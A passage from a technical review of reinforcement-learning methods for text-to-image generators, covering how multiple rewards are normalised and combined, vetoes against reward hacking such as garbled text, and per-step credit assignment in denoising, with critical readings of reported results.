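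A second problem, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO*, is that adding rewards before normalising can erase differences between groups. Suppose each group has two images, and each image earns 0 or 1 for the right number of giraffes and 0 or 1 for the right words on a sign. If the totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another, normalising gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both. (Their formula computes the variance by dividing by one less than the number of images. With the convention used earlier, the advantages would be −1 and 1.) They argue that the second group should produce a stronger update, because its better image got both things right.

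### Normalising each reward separately

Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward $k$ within the group, adds the results with weights $w_k$, and then normalises the sums over the whole batch:

$$A_i^{(k)} = \frac{r_i^{(k)} - \mathrm{mean}_{\mathrm{group}}(r^{(k)})}{\mathrm{std}_{\mathrm{group}}(r^{(k)})}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k A_i^{(k)}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\mathrm{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\mathrm{batch}}(A)} .$$

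In the group with totals of 0 and 2, each reward contributes −0.71 to one image and 0.71 to the other, so the sums are −1.41 and 1.41. In the other group, the images tie on one reward, so it contributes nothing and the sums are −0.71 and 0.71. The batch step preserves this difference because it divides both groups by the same number. The step is meant to keep updates at a steady size when a developer adds rewards. Without it, four uncorrelated rewards would produce advantages twice as large as one reward does. Training also sometimes failed to converge without the batch step.

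GDPO doesn't preserve every difference between images. Suppose three images score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, so each image's total is 1. The normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and the opposite for the second, so they cancel when the rewards are weighted equally. Liu, Dong and colleagues nevertheless give this as a case where GDPO keeps a signal that GRPO loses. The same cancellation happens whenever two equally weighted rewards have the same total for every image.

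GDPO also brings back the noise problem from the previous section, separately for each reward. If four images have preference scores between 0.2800 and 0.2806 and faithfulness scores between 0.4 and 1.0, the preference scores have almost no effect when the two are simply added, which is desirable if the gaps between them are noise. GDPO rescales those gaps to about the same size as the faithfulness gaps, so both rewards have the same influence on training.

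### Evidence from language models, and a little from images

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO only on language models. In one task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correctly formatted answers, while GDPO reached 32.8% and 80.7%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates totals of 1 and 2, but accuracy was only 29.3% and none of the answers had the right format.

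The math experiments rewarded models for answering correctly and for staying under a length limit. Across three models and five benchmarks, training with GDPO led to fewer violations of the limit than training with GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Accuracy was higher with GDPO in ten comparisons, lower in four and equal in one, so the claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO overstates the accuracy results.

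Language models trained to give correct, short answers learned the easier length reward first, whatever its weight. Halving the weight barely changed how often answers were too long. Granting the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised one model's accuracy on a hard benchmark from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The finding probably matters for image generators too, which could get credit for attractive lettering only if the words are right.

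For image generators, *Multi-GRPO* (2025) also computes a separate advantage for each reward, then averages them. On a task that combines lettering and colour, one of three reported scores rose from 0.869 with *Flow-GRPO* to 0.897, while the others changed little (0.947 to 0.952, and 0.943 to 0.938). The method also branches its denoising trajectories, so separate normalisation may not account for the whole gain. *APE* (2026) uses GDPO itself in image generation, but to train a model that rewrites prompts before the generator receives them.

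### Rewards that overlap

Normalising each reward separately gives them all the same spread, but if two rewards measure nearly the same thing, that thing still counts twice. Suppose a developer scales PickScore, HPSv2 and a faithfulness score to unit variance and adds them with equal weights. If the two preference scores, PickScore and HPSv2, have a correlation of 0.9 and neither correlates with faithfulness, the sum has a covariance of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 with each preference score and 1 with faithfulness.

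In late 2026, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, proposed to remove the overlap before adding. They collect the correlations between the rewards in a matrix $\Sigma$ and multiply the vector $\hat{\mathbf A}$ of normalised rewards by its inverse square root, an operation called whitening:

$$A = \mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\hat{\mathbf A}.$$

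Whitening turns the rewards into uncorrelated components that each stay as close as possible to one of the original rewards, and the developer's weights then apply to these components. The result is still a weighted sum of the original rewards, with new weights $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{w}$. For two rewards with a correlation of 0.6,

$$\Sigma^{-1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.19 & -0.40 \\ -0.40 & 1.19 \end{pmatrix}.$$

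Whitening changes weights of 1 and 1 to 0.79 and 0.79. The ratio is unchanged, so whitening has no effect after the final normalisation. Weights of 1 and 0.3 become 1.07 and −0.04. The second weight is negative, so training pushes the second reward down when the first is held fixed. For weights $a$ and $b$, the lighter reward gets a negative weight whenever the correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. At a correlation of 0.98, those weights become 2.94 and −2.01. Olaleye and colleagues observed this effect in a mathematics task where the two rewards nearly coincided. The reward for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

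Their other results, again from language models, are mixed. On tool calling with three rewards, the training reward was 3.8% higher than with GDPO, and higher in all seven pairs of runs. With four rewards, it was 3.9% higher, and higher in all three pairs. Accuracy on new problems was slightly lower with three rewards, which could be chance, and 3 percentage points lower with four. The method also normalises over the batch instead of the group, so the higher training reward may not come from whitening.

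Whether overlap between rewards is a fault depends on its cause and on what the developer means by a weight. If PickScore and HPSv2 agree because both score strong colours highly, counting that preference twice is harmful. If they agree because one image really is better, their agreement is the most reliable part of the signal. Whitening then reduces it relative to their differences, which may be mostly error.

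### Giving one reward priority

When one reward matters more than another, a weighted sum can't guarantee that it prevails. Suppose an image has a faithfulness advantage of −0.5 and an aesthetic advantage of 1.2. The sum is 0.7, so training makes an unfaithful image more likely because it is pretty. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a priority inversion. Lowering the aesthetic weight makes inversions rarer, but a large enough aesthetic advantage can still cause one.

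Their rule adds the two advantages as usual when both have the same sign. When the signs differ, the secondary advantage $s$, which has a weight of $\alpha$, can only shrink the primary advantage $p$:

$$A = p\,\Big(1 - \tanh\frac{\alpha\,|s|}{|p|}\Big).$$

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so the bracket is always positive. With $\alpha=1$, the image above gets −0.5 × (1 − tanh 2.4), or about −0.008. Its beauty cancels almost all of the penalty but can't turn it into a positive reward.

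That guarantee weakens afterwards, because the method subtracts the group's mean again. If the mean is −0.1, the image ends up with a positive advantage after all. But an image that is below average in faithfulness still can't rank above one that is above average. Yuan and colleagues tested their method only on language models. They report that it achieved the best results on the primary reward across several kinds of task, and competitive results on the secondary one.

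They prefer this rule to a gate, which switches off the secondary reward when an image fails the primary condition, because a gate treats all failing images alike. If ten images lack the giraffe, a gate gives none of them credit for looking better than the others.

### The Arena recipe

Ban and colleagues (October 2026) provide the most detailed published evidence on combining rewards for image generators. Training FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone had not clearly improved it. They added two checklists and a set of detectors for known kinds of reward hacking. They trained with *DiffusionNFT* on 10,000 prompts from Arena's users, with 24 images per prompt.

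The preference reward is either the paper's Arena model or PickScore. For the faithfulness reward, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 182,230 questions in advance, up to 70 for a single prompt. One prompt asks for a colouring-book page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Its questions include whether there are skulls, whether they are tiny and whether they are part of the mandala. When an object is missing, every question about it counts as "no". If the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, finds no skulls, for example, it is not asked the other two questions.

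A generator can satisfy such a list by adding too much to the image. One prompt described children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. After training on preference and faithfulness, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The constraint reward penalises such additions by using questions about what should be absent, including whether the image has no prominent objects that are not mentioned in the prompt.

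For the prompt "cat in red moccasins", however, a user may welcome an added carpet or window. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore labelled each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and a gate $g$ switches the constraint reward on only for the 3,140 strict prompts, such as one for a pixel-art spaceship with no background. Two of the researchers also labelled 400 prompts, and they agreed with Gemini on whether a prompt was strict for 89.5% of them. A drawback is that some neutral prompts also state an explicit constraint, and the gate keeps the checklist questions for it out of the reward.

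### A veto that never pays

After a first round of training with these three rewards, Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the best version and found two recurring reward hacks. The generator added garbled text that the prompt hadn't asked for, such as on a napkin, and it made illustrations look like photographs. They built a detector for each. The judge can detect garbled text from a single image. If the prompt calls for a non-photographic style, the judge also checks for a shift towards photographs by comparing the image with one that the original generator made for the same prompt, viewing the pair in both orders.

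The detectors act on the preference reward alone. With $z$ for the normalised preference score, and $v = 1$ if any applicable detector finds a hack and 0 otherwise, the score becomes

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0).$$

An image with $z = 1.2$ and a hack scores 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. One with $z = -0.5$ and a hack stays at −0.5, because the maximum is 0. Without a hack, both scores stay the same. The formula never raises a score, so images without a hack get no bonus.

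If clean images earned a bonus, the generator could get it with any picture that passes the detectors, for instance by never drawing text. A veto only removes what the generator might have gained from the hack. Clean images can still benefit indirectly, because training compares images within a group. If two images both have $z=1.2$ and one contains garbled text, the veto lowers that one to 0, so the clean one leads by 1.2. If both have $z=-0.5$, the veto changes neither score and they stay tied.

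The total reward is

$$R = \bar z_{\mathrm{pref}} + z_{\mathrm{faith}} + g\, z_{\mathrm{constr}},$$

with all weights equal to 1. The final step subtracts the group's mean from $R$, divides by the standard deviation of the batch, and turns the result into a weight between 0 and 1 for *DiffusionNFT*, where 0.5 leaves the generator unchanged. Take an image for a strict prompt with scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3. The total is 1.3. If the group's mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 1, the advantage is 1.0 and the weight 0.60. A detected hack would reduce the total to 0.1, the advantage to −0.2 and the weight to 0.48, so training would push the generator slightly away from the image.

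Ban and colleagues call their normalisation GDPO-style, but they compute each reward's mean and standard deviation over the batch instead of the group. Preference scores that are nearly equal within a group therefore stay nearly equal after normalisation, which avoids magnifying noise.

It also makes the veto apply unevenly. Whether $z$ is positive depends on how the image compares with images for other prompts, and Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable between prompts. Suppose all the images for one prompt have preference scores between −0.8 and −0.1. If the image scoring −0.1 contains garbled text, the veto has no effect, and the image still has the highest score in its group. Subtracting the group's mean before applying the veto would avoid this.

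### What each part contributed

The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained FLUX.2-dev to the original on 1,000 prompts. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Rewards | Arena reward, Gemini as judge | Arena reward, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| With the gated constraint reward | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
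| With the vetoes as well | 63.5% | 56.7% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 62.3% |

The largest step was from one reward to two. Faithfulness alone was worse than no training at all, with win rates of about 37%, because the images lost detail and style. The constraint reward clearly helped in two of the four columns and made almost no difference in the others. (The paper's text gives larger gains than its own table in one place, so the figures here are from the tables.)

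Training with many rewards can still produce a poor result. Ban and colleagues also tried the recipe released with *DiffusionNFT*, which combines PickScore, HPSv2 and a CLIP score and adds GenEval and text rewards in separate stages. The generator trained this way won only 29.0% of comparisons with Gemini as judge and 39.6% with GPT-5.4.

They then changed one design choice at a time:

| Change | Arena reward, Gemini | Arena reward, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
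|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint reward on all prompts → only strict ones | 60.5% → 64.2% | 55.6% → 56.2% | 52.0% → 58.1% | 49.9% → 61.1% |
| Detectors on all prompts → only where they apply | 55.9% → 63.5% | 50.0% → 56.7% | 57.0% → 57.1% | 55.2% → 58.5% |
| Detectors as an added reward → as a veto | 52.6% → 63.5% | 47.3% → 56.7% | 41.9% → 57.1% | 41.1% → 58.5% |

The veto has the strongest support, with gains of 9 to 17 points in every column. Scaling may explain part of the difference. If a detector flags 2% of images and the trainer normalises its output like the other rewards, a clean image gets 0.14 and a flagged one gets −7, which would overwhelm the other rewards. The veto beat this way of adding the rewards, but a smaller weight on the detector might have narrowed the gap.

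However, adding the vetoes didn't raise the generator's win rate. It changed which prompts the generator won on, with more wins for faithfulness and clean text and fewer for composition.

These figures come from single training runs, and the researchers chose the best of five checkpoints using the same prompts on which they report results. On 791 prompts from MMRB2, which were not used to choose the checkpoint, the win rate with Gemini as judge was 55.6% for preference and faithfulness, 56.3% with the constraint reward, 56.3% with the vetoes and 60.1% for the averaged generator. The order is similar, but the gain from the constraint reward nearly disappears.

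### Averaging two generators

A developer can train separate generators and average their weights instead of combining all the rewards in one run. *ReCAST* (2026) describes an earlier method, Rewarded Soups, that did this with models trained on different rewards. Ban and colleagues averaged the weights from a run without vetoes and a run with them. Both runs had trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen original model. If one run raised a weight by 0.04 and the other by 0.02, the average raises it by 0.03. Averaging needs no further training and produces a single generator that takes about as much compute to run as either of the two that were averaged.

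The parents often failed on different prompts. Of the 1,000 prompts, one parent clearly lost to the original on 204 and the other on 234, but both clearly lost on only 92. As a control, the researchers averaged two checkpoints from a single run. With PickScore as the preference reward and Gemini as judge, this average scored 56.1%, compared with 62.6% for the average across runs. With the Arena reward, the scores were 64.4% and 66.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

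That second comparison is also weaker because its two sides averaged the LoRA adapters differently. A LoRA adapter stores each weight change as a product of two matrices, $BA$. The control averaged $B$ and $A$ separately, while the average across runs used the products. With single numbers in place of matrices, 2 × 3 and 4 × 1 have an average of 5, but averaging the factors first gives 3 × 2 = 6. With PickScore, both versions averaged the factors, so that comparison is fairer.

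Even there, some of the gain may come from undoing excessive training rather than from combining skills. When two runs change the weights in different directions, averaging the two models gives one that is closer to the original generator than either of them. If the changes were equally large and at right angles, the average change would be only 71% as large as each. The changes at two checkpoints of a single run have more similar directions, so averaging shrinks them less. Scaling down the changes from a single run would test this explanation, but the published comparisons don't include that test.

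### Results on the leaderboard

Visitors to Arena then compared the trained generators with others in blind votes:

| Generator | Original | Trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 | about 69 ± 19 |
| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 | about 20 ± 14 |

The margins of error on the differences assume that the errors in the two ratings are independent. For FLUX.2-dev, the gain corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original model. Most of the gain came from the first three rewards, which raised the rating to 1190.3. The vetoes and averaging added another 12 points, which is within the margin of error.

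Ideogram-4's expected win rate is about 53% (roughly 51% to 55%). Its rating was the highest of any open model in Arena's ranking of early September 2026, though below the best closed models, at 1261 and 1258. Its training used the preference, faithfulness and constraint rewards, without vetoes or averaging. It also needed a text reward, because training had damaged its lettering. For each requested phrase, that reward gives 0.5 for an exact match, up to 0.3 for similarity and up to 0.2 for the share of words present. If the requested phrase is OPEN DAILY and the image shows OPEN DALY, with a similarity of 0.9, the reward is 0 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37.

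All six researchers list Arena Intelligence, the company that runs the leaderboard, as an affiliation. Blind voting makes it hard to favour a generator in any single comparison. But the training prompts, the votes behind the reward model and the final test all came from the same website, and other developers don't have 5 million of its votes to train on. Outsiders can check a smaller version of the recipe, which uses PickScore and 1,000 prompts that the team plans to release. In the team's test, this version won 61.5% of comparisons with Gemini as judge and 60.4% with GPT-5.4.

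### What other developers disclose

Reports on other released generators usually list the rewards without explaining how they were balanced. In *JoyAI-Image*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) use *Flow-GRPO*'s method to train a generator from the Chinese retailer JD on two rewards, one for aesthetics and one for agreement with the prompt. Their formula contains a single reward $R$, but they don't give the weights or the rule for combining the two scores into $R$. They say the mix improved both appearance and faithfulness to the prompt, but report no comparison with training on either reward alone.

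Lee (2026), in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, names four rewards for the open-weight generator of the American company Krea: aesthetics, prompt following, lettering, and the absence of structural faults such as extra fingers and malformed limbs. Apart from the last, the list closely resembles *WeLM-Image*'s. The Krea team added the reward for avoiding structural faults because training on aesthetics and prompt following produced images that looked plausible at first glance but had faults that general-purpose judges often missed. The prompt-following reward uses a separate rubric for each prompt. The report doesn't give the rewards' weights either.

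Krea's prompt expander is a language model that turns a short request into a detailed description for the generator. Krea trains it with GDPO on rewards for the resulting images and for faithfulness to the request. Safety checks gate the whole reward because violations are too rare to provide a steady signal. This is stricter than Arena's veto, which leaves the credit for faithfulness intact.

The expander also gets a reward for visual variety among the images in a group, because without it the expander tended to produce one safe style that scored well. When the team lowered this reward's weight during training, variety collapsed once the weight became too small, so they kept the reward active throughout.

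## Can the reward say which denoising steps mattered?

All the rewards described so far are computed on the finished image, and GRPO gives the resulting advantage to every denoising step. But the steps contribute very unequally, because early ones settle the layout and late ones refine details. In *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) generated images with one random step and the rest deterministic. The PickScores varied most when the random step was among the first three, and hardly at all when it came near the end.

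Suppose the generator makes two images for a prompt that asks for four giraffes. In image A, the early steps lay out four giraffes, but a late step distorts their heads. In image B, the early steps lay out only three, but the late steps draw them cleanly. The table shows the scores one might expect at each stage:

| Image | Start | After early steps | Finished | Early change | Late change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
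| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

GRPO uses only the scores of the finished images, so all of A's steps get an advantage of −1 and all of B's get +1. The update makes A's correct layout less likely because of a later mistake. If GRPO compared the changes in score instead, A's early steps would get +1 and its late steps −1.

Such errors average out over many images. The sampler draws the noise for the late steps independently of the layout, so that noise sometimes raises and sometimes lowers the score of a good layout, but good layouts still score higher on average. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) puts many of these training methods into one mathematical form and shows that estimates based on final scores are unbiased but get noisier for late steps, which have little effect on the score. Separate rewards for each step should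 therefore help mainly by reducing noise.

### Rewarding the change in score

To score an unfinished image, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, finish it first. From each noisy state $x_t$ of a rollout, they run the deterministic sampler to the end and apply an ordinary reward model to the result. With $R_t$ for this score and steps counted down from $T$ to 0, the reward for the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ is the change in score, which they then normalise within the group as usual, separately at each step:

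$$\Delta R_t^i = R_{t-1}^i - R_t^i .$$

A rollout's changes in score add up to $R_0 - R_T$, its final score minus the score of the image that the deterministic sampler makes from the same starting noise. Subtracting that second score removes most of the variation caused by the random starting noise.

With ten denoising steps, completing every state takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 extra runs of the network per rollout, and the reward model scores 11 images instead of one. A group of 24 rollouts needs 264 scores, which is practical with PickScore but much less so with a judge that answers 20 questions about each image. Deng and colleagues report that 20 training steps take 19 GPU hours this way, and 11 when they jump to the finished image in a single step.

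They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO's settings. GenEval reached 0.97, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO. Text accuracy was 0.95 versus 0.92, and PickScore was 24.64 versus 23.31. The gain in PickScore over the original generator was almost twice as large as Flow-GRPO's.

The step rewards also revealed a problem with the sampler. At Flow-GRPO's noise setting of 0.7, every rollout that Deng and colleagues plotted dropped in score at the second-to-last step. Leftover noise from the sampler may be the cause, since almost no steps remain to remove it. Deng and colleagues therefore adjust the noise separately for each step, raising it when about as many rollouts improve as get worse and lowering it otherwise. DenseGRPO also beat Flow-GRPO without this adjustment, so the step rewards help on their own.

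### Extra credit for turning points

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, use the same step rewards in a method called TurningPoint-GRPO. They noticed that $R_t$ often rises and falls several times during a rollout, and they give extra credit to steps that reverse its trend. A step is a turning point if it meets three conditions:

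- The previous step moved the score against the rollout's overall direction.
- This step moves it in the overall direction.
- The final score differs from $R_t$ in that direction too.

The reward for such a step is the whole remaining change:

$$r_t^{\mathrm{agg}} = R_0 - R_t .$$

Suppose the scores along a four-step rollout are 0.50, 0.40, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.80. The score rises overall, but it falls in the first step and rises in the second, so the second step is a turning point. Its reward increases from 0.05, the change during that step, to 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, the change from the start of that step to the end of the rollout. A step that starts a lasting decline gets a larger penalty in the same way. A stricter version of the rule also requires the remaining steps to move the score further in the same direction overall, so the new reward is always larger in size than the old one. The first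 step has no earlier step to compare with, so it gets the change over the whole rollout if its own change is in the overall direction.

The argument for this extra credit is weak. In the example, the last two steps keep their own rewards of 0.25 and 0.10, so the rewards add up to 0.65 although the score rose by only 0.30. Scores that moved up and down at random would also have turning points. The remaining change also depends on noise that the sampler draws after the turning point, so the rule brings back some of the luck that step rewards are meant to remove.

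Tong and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with both methods in the same setup. With the stricter rule, the new method scored higher than Flow-GRPO on GenEval (0.973 vs. 0.967), text accuracy (0.965 vs. 0.958) and PickScore (24.67 vs. 24.02). Without the KL penalty, it needed about 700 training steps to reach the PickScore that Flow-GRPO reached after about 2,300. Each step takes longer because of the extra images, but the new method was also ahead when both had the same training time.

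The main comparison has no run that uses step rewards without turning points, so it doesn't show whether the extra credit helps. DenseGRPO's larger lead in PickScore doesn't settle this either, because Flow-GRPO scored 23.31 in DenseGRPO's comparison and 24.02 in this one.

### A reward model for noisy images

*DRM* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) scores noisy states directly, without finishing the denoising first. Most reward models have learned only from finished images, but an image generator processes noisy ones throughout its pretraining. Zhang and colleagues therefore take Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, remove its last three layers and add a small network that outputs a score. They train it on 1.4 million human choices between two images. For each choice, they add noise to both images at the same random level $t$ and then use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

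On finished images from HPSv3's test set, this model predicts 74.0% of the choices, compared with 66.3% for a version of HPSv3 of similar size and 76.9% for the full HPSv3. Much of its accuracy comes from pretraining as a generator. In a lower-resolution test, the model reached 71.9% accuracy when it started from the pretrained weights and 59.3% when it started from random weights, with the same amount of training in both cases.

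Their training method, Step-GRPO, draws $k$ possible next states from the same noisy state and compares their scores $f(x_t,t,c)$:

$$A_t^i = \frac{f(x_t^i,t,c) - \mathrm{mean}(f(x_t^1,t,c),\dots,f(x_t^k,t,c))}{\mathrm{std}(f(x_t^1,t,c),\dots,f(x_t^k,t,c))} .$$

By default, $k$ is 6. Earlier steps can't affect the comparison because all the candidates share them, and later steps haven't happened yet. The added computation is one pass through the reward model for each candidate, plus training the reward model, which took one pass over the data on 64 graphics processors.

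Zhang and colleagues used this reward to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, first with Flow-GRPO's method and then with Step-GRPO:

| Training | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 |
| Flow-GRPO's method | 1.14 | 16.95 | 10.07 |
| Step-GRPO | 1.17 | 17.04 | 10.28 |

Step-GRPO learned about 3.5 times faster, measured in GPU hours, but its final scores were only slightly higher. The HPSv3 result is weak evidence of better images, because HPSv3 and the new reward model were trained on much of the same data. Another baseline, trained on PickScore itself, raised its PickScore by only 0.18, compared with 1.59 in the original Flow-GRPO experiment, so the baselines may have had little training.

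### Branching from a shared state

Another way to isolate a step's effect is to generate several images from the same noisy state and score only the finished images. This works with any reward model.

In TempFlow-GRPO, He and colleagues run the deterministic sampler up to step $k$, take one random step, and finish deterministically:

$$R_k^i = r\big(\mathrm{ODE}(\mathrm{SDE}(x_k,\epsilon^i)),\,c\big).$$

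Here SDE is the random step with noise $\epsilon^i$, and ODE is the deterministic completion. They use four starting noises with six branches each, and compare only images with the same starting noise. Only one step is random, so it must account for all the differences between images in the same group. But if all ten steps branch this way, a prompt needs 240 finished and scored images instead of 24.

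He and colleagues also change how much each step counts. Under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the gradient from a step of length $h$ at time $t$ has a factor proportional to $\sqrt{h(1-t)/t}$. For steps of equal length, this factor is nine times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$, although the step at $t=0.1$ comes late in denoising and hardly changes the image. To correct this, they multiply each step's objective by the size of its noise, which is proportional to $\sqrt{ht/(1-t)}$. The product is proportional to $h$, so steps of equal length have equal factors.

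On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.97 on GenEval after 3,800 training steps. Flow-GRPO was at 0.88 by then and needed 5,600 steps to reach 0.95. On PickScore, TempFlow-GRPO led by about 1.7%. Most of the GenEval improvement seems to come from the weights. After 1,200 training steps, weighting alone had raised the score from 0.82 to 0.92, while branching added about 5 points and the comparison by starting noise about 2. But the weights are the same for every image, so they can't show which denoising steps went well in a particular one.

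TreeGRPO and BranchGRPO use branching mainly to save computation, because images that share their early steps need those steps only once. Ding and Ye (2025), in *TreeGRPO*, start from one noise and split every state into three at three consecutive steps, which gives 27 images. They normalise the final scores, then pass the advantages back up the tree. A step that leads to a split gets a weighted average of the advantages of the steps that follow it:

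$$A(e') = \sum_{e} w_e\,A(e), \qquad w_e = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(e)}{\sum_{j}\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(j)} .$$

The weights depend on how probable each following step was. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BranchGRPO*, instead average the scores of all the images that descend from a state $n$, and then compare states at the same depth $d$:

$$A_d(n) = \frac{\bar r(n) - \mu_d}{\sigma_d} ,$$

where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of these averages at that depth.

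Suppose the first split produces states A and B, and each leads to two images. A's images score 0.9 and 0.3, and B's score 0.5 and 0.3. The advantages of the four images are 1.63, −0.82, 0 and −0.82. With equal weights, TreeGRPO averages the advantages under each state, which gives 0.41 to the step that led to A and −0.41 to the step that led to B. For A's second image, training then makes the last step less likely but the first step more likely, whereas GRPO would make both less likely. BranchGRPO compares the average scores, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and gives the same two early steps +1 and −1.

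Both papers use *DanceGRPO* as their main baseline and don't compare with Flow-GRPO. They train on HPS-v2.1:

| Generator | Method | Seconds per iteration | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Original | – | 0.273 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | DanceGRPO | 173.5 | 0.356 | 1.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | TreeGRPO | 72.0 | 0.374 | 1.33 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Original | – | 0.313 | 1.11 |
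| FLUX.1-dev | DanceGRPO | 698 | 0.360 | 1.61 |
| FLUX.1-dev | BranchGRPO | 493 | 0.363 | 1.60 |
| FLUX.1-dev | BranchGRPO, updating fewer steps | 314 | 0.369 | 1.63 |

Training is much faster, but the final scores improve only slightly. The abstract of *BranchGRPO* reports a gain of up to 16% over DanceGRPO, while the largest gain in HPS-v2.1 here is 2.5%. The abstract's figure may come from the basic version's gain over the untrained FLUX.1-dev, which is also 16%.

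In Lee and colleagues' framework, GRPO, BranchGRPO and TempFlow-GRPO all estimate the same quantity from finished images. They differ in how many branches they use at each step and how heavily they weight that step. A simpler design, which allocates compute to each step based on how good its estimates are, also reached 0.97 on GenEval with about a fifth of TempFlow-GRPO's estimated training compute.

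### How reliable are scores for unfinished images?

The quickest way to finish a partly denoised image is to use the network's prediction of the clean image. Early in sampling, that prediction is blurry. If a giraffe could still end up on the left or the right, the prediction may show two faint giraffes, and a reward model trained on finished images has no sound basis for scoring it. *ImageReward* had already found that scores of these predictions were reliable only after about 30 of 40 steps.

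Deng and colleagues tested the consequences for training. With one-step predictions, DenseGRPO did worse than Flow-GRPO. Two steps were better and full completion was best, even for the same GPU time. So inaccurate step rewards can be worse than a single accurate reward at the end. (The survey by Liu and colleagues describes DenseGRPO as using the one-step prediction, which is the version that failed.)

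Deterministic completion gives a clean image, but only one of the many that the stochastic sampler could have reached from the same state. Its reward can therefore differ from the average over those images, although Tong and colleagues treat the two as equal. They reason that both samplers produce the same distribution of images, but this holds only for all images together, not for those reached from one particular state. Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes, and the stochastic sampler, continuing from some state, produces four half the time and three the other half. With *Flow-GRPO*'s counting reward, the average is 0.875, but the deterministic completion scores either 1 or 0.75. The error is probably largest for early states, from which the final images vary most.

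At late denoising steps the scores hardly differ, so DenseGRPO's normalisation at each step magnifies the scorer's errors, as normalisation does in any group of images with nearly equal scores.

Zhang and colleagues' model was built for noisy images, but it also becomes less accurate as the noise increases:

| Noise level (1,000 is pure noise) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0% |
| 500 | 73.0% |
| 750 | 65.1% |

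Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a very noisy state doesn't yet determine the picture. The test stops at a noise level of 750, so it doesn't cover the first two of ten equal steps, which lead to levels of 900 and 800. Those steps were among the ones that most affected the score in He and colleagues' experiment. The test also compared different pictures, whereas Step-GRPO compares candidates one step away from the same state, where accuracy is probably lower.

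### Less reward hacking, or just faster training?

Assigning credit to the right steps doesn't change which images the reward model scores highly. If it gives higher scores to strong colours, step rewards identify the steps that strengthen them, and the generator may learn to exploit this bias sooner. But less noisy updates could also reduce drift from the original model that doesn't raise the reward. When He and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv3, TempFlow-GRPO reached in 80 training steps the score that Flow-GRPO reached in 300, with a lower KL divergence.

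Two of the papers measured image quality with DeQA, which wasn't part of the reward. The table shows DeQA after training on each of three rewards:

| Experiment | Method | GenEval reward | Text reward | PickScore reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues (original: 4.07) | Flow-GRPO | 4.01 | 4.06 | 4.22 |
| Deng and colleagues | DenseGRPO | 3.83 | 4.02 | 4.06 |
| Tong and colleagues (original: 3.83) | Flow-GRPO | 3.86 | 3.46 | 3.97 |
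| Tong and colleagues | TempFlow-GRPO, branching only | 3.40 | 2.76 | 3.86 |
| Tong and colleagues | TurningPoint-GRPO, stricter rule | 3.98 | 3.48 | 3.99 |

DenseGRPO reached a higher reward than Flow-GRPO on all three tasks, but its image quality was lower on all three. Deng and colleagues acknowledge slight reward hacking on some tasks. But Flow-GRPO's image quality might have dropped by a similar amount if it had reached the same reward.

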